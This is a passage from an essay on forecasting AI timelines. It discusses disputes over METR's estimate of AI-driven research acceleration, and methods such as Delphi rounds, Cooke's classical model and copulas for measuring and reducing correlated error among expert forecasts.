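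The filtered model shows how dependent the methods are. The forecasters kept their August model and its parameter ranges, but discarded every run that did not show a speed-up of about 1.7x in November. Given the 4 percent figure, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version would reach that level. Those runs tend to have extreme parameter values, such as ones that have AI already matching the median researcher's taste in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the forecast date moved later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x implied slower growth than most of the surviving runs had.

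The group published quickly, called its search for the cause of the August error highly preliminary, and invited corrections. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

### Disagreement from other data

Different people reacted to METR's report in similar ways, and their analyses overlap. In her post on the report, Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Tadepalli (2026) says in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that he first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind. Both he and Cotra had shown that AI's help to researchers could account for the whole acceleration. Both had used the same informal polls, in which Anthropic staff clicked an emoji to say how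 much faster the latest model made them, and had assumed that computing power for experiments had grown at its usual rate.

Tadepalli now thinks that assumption is wrong, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual experiment compute would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no further help from AI. The labour speed-up needed to double the pace of progress would then fall from 5.3x to about 3x. The two explainers agreed partly because neither allowed for this extra compute.

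He also checked the polls against data from another company. The October polls had reached a speed-up of 12x, but even 7x would mean, by Greenblatt's formula, that Anthropic should prefer losing 91 percent of its experiment compute to losing its best AI models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3x. This probably understates the speed-up, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant and the answers don't count the help it gave. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much. OpenAI's figures could have independently confirmed the six November dates, but they point to slower progress.

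*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for time horizons. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, and a constant gap would not affect the growth rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

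Changing an assumption inside the model can have as much effect as changing the data. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026, on LessWrong) adapts the group's November model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which an AI can practise because it soon learns the answer. The second is judging whether a good score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve as fast as the group assumes, AI that can outperform top experts at nearly all mental work arrives in June 2027, close to the group's median of July. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that speed, such AI arrives in February 2029. That 20-month difference is slightly larger than the gap between the earliest and latest of the six November dates, although those dates are for an easier milestone.

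Some forecasters therefore agreed with the direction of the November update but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz also thinks that many people were late to update on what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that METR's report prompted them to do so. If so, the shorter forecasts in November contain less new evidence than the number of people who revised them would suggest.

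## How can forecasters measure and reduce shared error?

Forecasters can reduce shared error by collecting estimates before people discuss them, recruiting from groups that seldom talk to each other, and keeping each expert's estimates together in a simulation. Measuring shared error is harder because it requires questions with known answers. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from other fields, such as nuclear safety and climate science.

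### Estimates before discussion

The easiest remedy is to ask everyone privately for an estimate and their reasons, let the group talk, and then ask again. The Delphi method, a long-established way of consulting experts, uses rounds like this. Organisers should publish the private estimates as well as the final ones, because the final ones are less useful for averaging once people have deferred to each other, as in the earlier example of ten readers who each moved halfway towards a famous forecaster.

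Discussion can also hide how uncertain a group is. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, argues in Resources' *Iceman Cometh* that people who must reach agreement focus on the likely outcomes because the unlikely ones are harder to agree on.

Participants still need to discuss the question itself beforehand. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement* (2018), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 glaciologists how much melting in Greenland and Antarctica would raise the sea. They had to discard two experts' answers because one had misread the baseline and the other had defined the physical processes differently.

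### Recording where each number came from

Forecasters can often disclose whose judgment they rely on in one sentence beside the forecast. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests, for example, saying that you defer to Ajeya Cotra because she appears to have given the question the most thought. Listing the studies behind each forecast also helps, because whoever combines the forecasts can then count each study once.

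In a comment on that post, a reader proposed measuring deference by asking people for a probability, showing them somebody else's, and asking again. The size of the shift implies a correlation between their errors. If people start out equally accurate and independent, and all move a quarter of the way towards the same forecaster, their errors will have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation is 0.5 if they move halfway and 0.9 if they move three quarters of the way. By the effective-number formula, a crowd of any size then counts as at most 10, 2 or 1.1 independent experts, respectively.

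Experts may not bother to write down their reasons, because doing so takes effort. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents a payment scheme that rewards them for it. Experts report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and a supervisor updates a forecast after each one. Each expert's pay depends on how much their report improved the supervisor's forecast. The supervisor must promise to ignore any number that comes without reasons, because otherwise an expert could earn the same for less work. Under these rules, no expert gains by lying or withholding reasons if the others are honest. This result is mathematical, not experimental, and the payments can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which could take decades for a long-range AI forecast.

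No scheme can record deference that people do not notice in themselves. Another commenter on the forum post spent a year asking people whose timelines they relied on, and many did not answer.

### Recruiting from separate groups

European regulators required two elicitations (structured interviews in which experts give numerical estimates) for models of nuclear accidents. Different teams recruited different experts and followed the same protocol, and the two teams' results were close. Bamber and his co-authors, who describe this case, say few projects could afford to do the same.

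They did something similar, holding one workshop in Washington and one near London, and tried not to invite several people from the same research group. For the year 2100 in a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, the American panel's median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets was 48 cm and the European panel's was 42 cm. The 95th percentiles were further apart, at 157 and 198 cm.

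The two panels could still share a mistake, since glaciologists on both continents read the same journals. Bamber and colleagues also asked experts whether recent changes in each ice sheet came mainly from natural variability or from outside causes such as warming, and let them split their votes. The votes divided almost evenly for West Antarctica, but 19.2 of 22 went to outside causes for Greenland. If that majority is wrong, recruiting on two continents did not prevent the shared mistake, though asking the question at least showed where the panel was most exposed to one.

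Recruiting more widely can also bring in people who know less, since perhaps only a few hundred people have seen AI research at a leading company from the inside. Suppose one insider typically misses a date by five years. Averaging in a second insider, equally accurate but with an error correlation of 0.8, reduces the typical miss to 4.7 years. Averaging in an outsider instead, who typically misses by ten years but makes unrelated errors, reduces it to 4.5 years if the outsider gets a weight of 20 percent. With equal weights, the typical miss rises to 5.6 years. Independent outsiders can therefore improve a forecast even when they know much less, but a plain average can cancel the improvement.

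### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

To set such weights, an organiser needs to know how accurate each expert is. Cooke's "classical model", developed in the 1980s, measures this with test questions from the experts' own field, using answers that the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. A separate score rewards narrow ranges. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight, which is zero if the accuracy score falls below a cutoff.

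On a test of 16 questions, an expert's accuracy score is 0.99 if one true answer falls below the expert's range, one falls above it and the rest split evenly around the medians. If four fall above the range, none below and the rest split evenly, the score is 0.04. With four above and four below, it is about 0.001. In the ice-sheet study, only eight of the 20 remaining experts reached the cutoff of 0.01.

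In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They calculated the weights from 80 percent of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, repeating this for different splits. The weighted forecast beat an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. Its ranges were narrower but slightly less well calibrated.

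Most of the improvement in the middle estimates came from pooling the experts' full ranges instead of averaging their medians. Averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as the weighted method. Weighting the experts by their scores therefore reduced errors by only about 12 percent beyond equal-weight pooling. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the same questions were used to set the weights and measure the errors. In their review, McAndrew and colleagues, who have no stake in Cooke's method, also found only marginal gains from elaborate weighting.

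The weights are also unstable. For the ice-sheet panel, Cooke and his co-authors tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received weight on at least one choice, and seven of them had all of it on some choices and none on others. Cooke and his co-authors concluded that the test supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights. In the final combination, two experts held 58 percent of the weight. Even if all the experts' errors were independent, weights that uneven would make the panel equivalent to about five equally weighted experts instead of 20.

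The method is also fairly demanding, as Hanea and Nane note in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on the best set of test questions often takes longer than writing them. They also advise against sending a questionnaire to a large number of experts and hoping that enough reply, which is roughly how most big surveys of AI researchers work.

The most serious objection concerns long-range forecasts. The 49-study test scored experts on more questions of the same kind, not on the quantities the studies set out to estimate. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, experts can rarely be truly tested on those quantities. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* adds that experts are hard to calibrate against known data when the event is unlike anything observed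 before. A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether AI research will start to accelerate itself.

The accuracy score also assumes that the test questions are independent, but a fast year for AI raises the results on most benchmarks together. Someone who happened to expect a fast year would do well on all 16 questions and receive a large weight for one good guess.

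Test questions can also measure how correlated two experts' errors are, though a short test gives a very rough estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 on 16 independent questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.7. With 100 questions, the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even then, a large group of experts with this correlation between each pair could be equivalent to nine independent experts or to only two.

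### Keeping each expert's numbers together

Oil companies use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate reserves and costs. PetroWiki's *Challenges with probabilistic models* gives the rule that each run should be a case an expert would agree is possible. Mixing inputs from different people or studies often breaks this rule.

Suppose a takeoff model uses the rate of software progress both to set today's pace and to calculate the returns to software research. One study estimates the rate at 0.99 and another at 0.39. If the simulation picks a study at random separately for each purpose, half of its runs will use 0.99 for one and 0.39 for the other, though both should be the same number. Picking one study at the start of each run and using its rate throughout avoids this inconsistency.

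Forecasters can do the same with people by picking one expert in each run and using all of that expert's answers. In Froolow's survey on AI catastrophe, this change raised the average risk from 9.6 to 17.3 percent. The method also prevents the common mistake of averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges. Cooke and his co-authors give the example of two experts whose 90 percent ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Picking one expert per run gives results near 0 and near 10, which reflects their disagreement.

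The drawback is that every expert must answer every question, including those outside their speciality. Picking an expert is also not enough, because each answer is still a range. The simulation must specify whether, in that expert's view, a high value of one quantity tends to come with a high value of another.

### Asking how quantities move together

The ice-sheet study asked its experts about dependence between quantities. Sea level depends on how much snow each ice sheet gains, how much meltwater runs off it and how much ice slides into the sea. Three processes on three ice sheets make nine quantities, or 36 pairs. That was too many to ask about, so Bamber and his co-authors chose ten pairs within the ice sheets and three between them.

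For each pair, the experts answered two questions. If the sliding ice exceeds your median, what is the chance that the meltwater also exceeds your median? If the sliding ice exceeds your 95th percentile, what is the chance that the meltwater also exceeds your 95th percentile? For unrelated quantities, the answers are 50 and 5 percent. Experts who disliked giving numbers could choose a phrase, such as "weak positive", which the analysts converted to 60 and 30 percent.

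The second question matters because two quantities that are usually loosely related can become closely related in extreme conditions. Share prices, for example, tend to move more closely together in a crash than on a normal day.

*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) later reanalysed the answers. The table shows the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C.

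| | Quantities independent | With the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.5 cm | 0 cm |
| Median | 48 cm | 44 cm |
| Mean | 59 cm | 59 cm |
| 95th percentile | 148 cm | 165 cm |
| Chance of more than 2 metres | 1% | 4.8% |

The average did not change and the 95th percentile rose by only 11 percent, but the chance of an extreme outcome rose almost fivefold. An engineer designing a sea wall for a one-in-a-hundred case would plan for 2 metres assuming independence and about 2.6 metres using the experts' answers. Likewise, forecasters can often ignore dependence when estimating a median date for advanced AI, but not when estimating the chance that it arrives within a year.

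The answers are guesses about relationships that nobody has measured, and people find them hard to give. Werner, Hanea and Morales describe an experiment from 2000 in which asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth of six methods for accuracy and among the worst for producing consistent answers. Some of the glaciologists' answers were also inconsistent. One expert put the chance of extreme meltwater, given extreme sliding, at 70 percent, but the closest Kurowicka and her co-authors could get while respecting the expert's other answers was 47 percent.

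The experts answered these questions only for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, and Bamber and his co-authors applied the same relationships to every other date and temperature. Experts who give good ranges don't necessarily judge dependence well, so their test scores may not show whose judgments of dependence to trust.

### Copulas

To use such answers, a simulation must link the separate ranges. It can do this with a copula, which describes how the percentiles of several quantities go together, whatever the quantities are. In each run, the simulation draws a set of linked percentiles, such as the 80th for one parameter and the 70th for another, and looks up the value at that percentile in each parameter's own range. The ranges stay exactly as the experts gave them. A theorem by Abe Sklar guarantees that any joint distribution can be split into a separate distribution for each quantity and a copula.

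Copulas with the same overall correlation can give very different chances that two extremes coincide. In the ice-sheet reanalysis, a Gaussian copula, based on the bell curve, and a Gumbel copula both gave a 70 percent chance that one quantity exceeds its median if the other does. The chance that one exceeds its 95th percentile if the other does was 31 percent with the Gaussian copula and 50 percent with the Gumbel. Bamber and his co-authors warn that common spreadsheet add-ons for simulation impose the Gaussian version. A modeller who enters a sensible correlation in one of these add-ons may still underestimate how often two extremes coincide.

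Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using copulas to estimate the risks of AI in business processes, with a warehouse and delivery chain as the example. Perrier suggests borrowing distributions from similar technologies until there is enough data on AI. This would give modellers a starting point, but the correlations they borrowed would still be guesses.

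### When nobody knows the correlation

A modeller who can't defend any single correlation can report the result at several, such as 0, 0.5 and 0.8. If the conclusion is the same at all three, the modeller doesn't yet need to settle which correlation is right. Running all three takes a few minutes of computing time.

Sometimes a modeller can calculate limits that hold however the conditions depend on each other. If two conditions have probabilities p and q, the chance that both hold is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). For Tadepalli's two conditions for a software intelligence explosion, the limits were 41 and 56 percent, a fairly narrow range because one condition held in 85 percent of draws. For two conditions that each have a probability of 50 percent, the limits are 0 and 50 percent, a range too wide to be much use.

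Assuming perfect correlation does not always give a safe upper limit. Suppose a project faces two possible ten-month delays, each with a 4 percent chance. If they always occur together, there is a 96 percent chance of no delay, so the 95th percentile is zero. If they never occur together, the chance of a ten-month delay is 8 percent, so the 95th percentile is ten months. In the ice-sheet study, the 95th percentile for 2300 was 823 cm assuming independence, 966 cm using the experts' answers about dependence, and 1,208 cm assuming the three ice sheets were perfectly correlated, though even that is not a strict maximum.

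### Measuring output instead of asking staff

None of these methods corrects a bias that everyone in a company shares. Forecasters can measure coding uplift with a randomised trial instead of asking staff. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

Such trials become harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Companies could combine a large survey with a small random sample of the same people's tasks, which they would time. If people report a 4x speedup in the survey and the sample shows that they overstate it by a factor of 1.5, the corrected figure is about 2.7x. The company would have to repeat the sample because the bias may grow. A small sample also leaves a wide margin of error. If the factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2, the corrected figure is between 2x and 3.3x.

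Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a high or low number, but they depend on the company for access, and the company may redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November report. A trusted evaluator can also create a new shared error, since many forecasters may rely on its report. Using two evaluators with separate methods and data would reduce this risk but cost roughly twice as much.

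### A forecast that shows its sources

In an invented example of good practice, a forecaster uses the simple uplift model to estimate the time until an Automated Coder exists. The model multiplies the number of doublings still needed by the months each doubling takes.

| Input | Median | 80 percent range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed to go from 2x to 20x | 4.25 | 3 to 6 | Today's 2x from one company's staff surveys, the 20x her own guess |
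| Months per doubling | 5 | 3 to 8.3 | The same surveys, raised from 4 after she read Kokotajlo's forecast |

Her median is 21 months. Because both inputs rely on the same surveys, she does not treat them as independent. If staff exaggerate today's uplift, and exaggerate it more than they did a year ago, then the true number of doublings is higher and each one takes longer. She reports three versions:

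| Correlation between the inputs | 80 percent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 to 39 months | 12% |
| 0.5 (her main forecast) | 10 to 45 months | 16% |
| 0.8 | 9 to 48 months | 18% |

She says the 0.5 is a judgment, not a measurement. She also publishes the 17-month estimate she wrote down before reading anyone else's. Anyone who wants to average her forecast with Kokotajlo's should use that estimate, because the other four months came from him.
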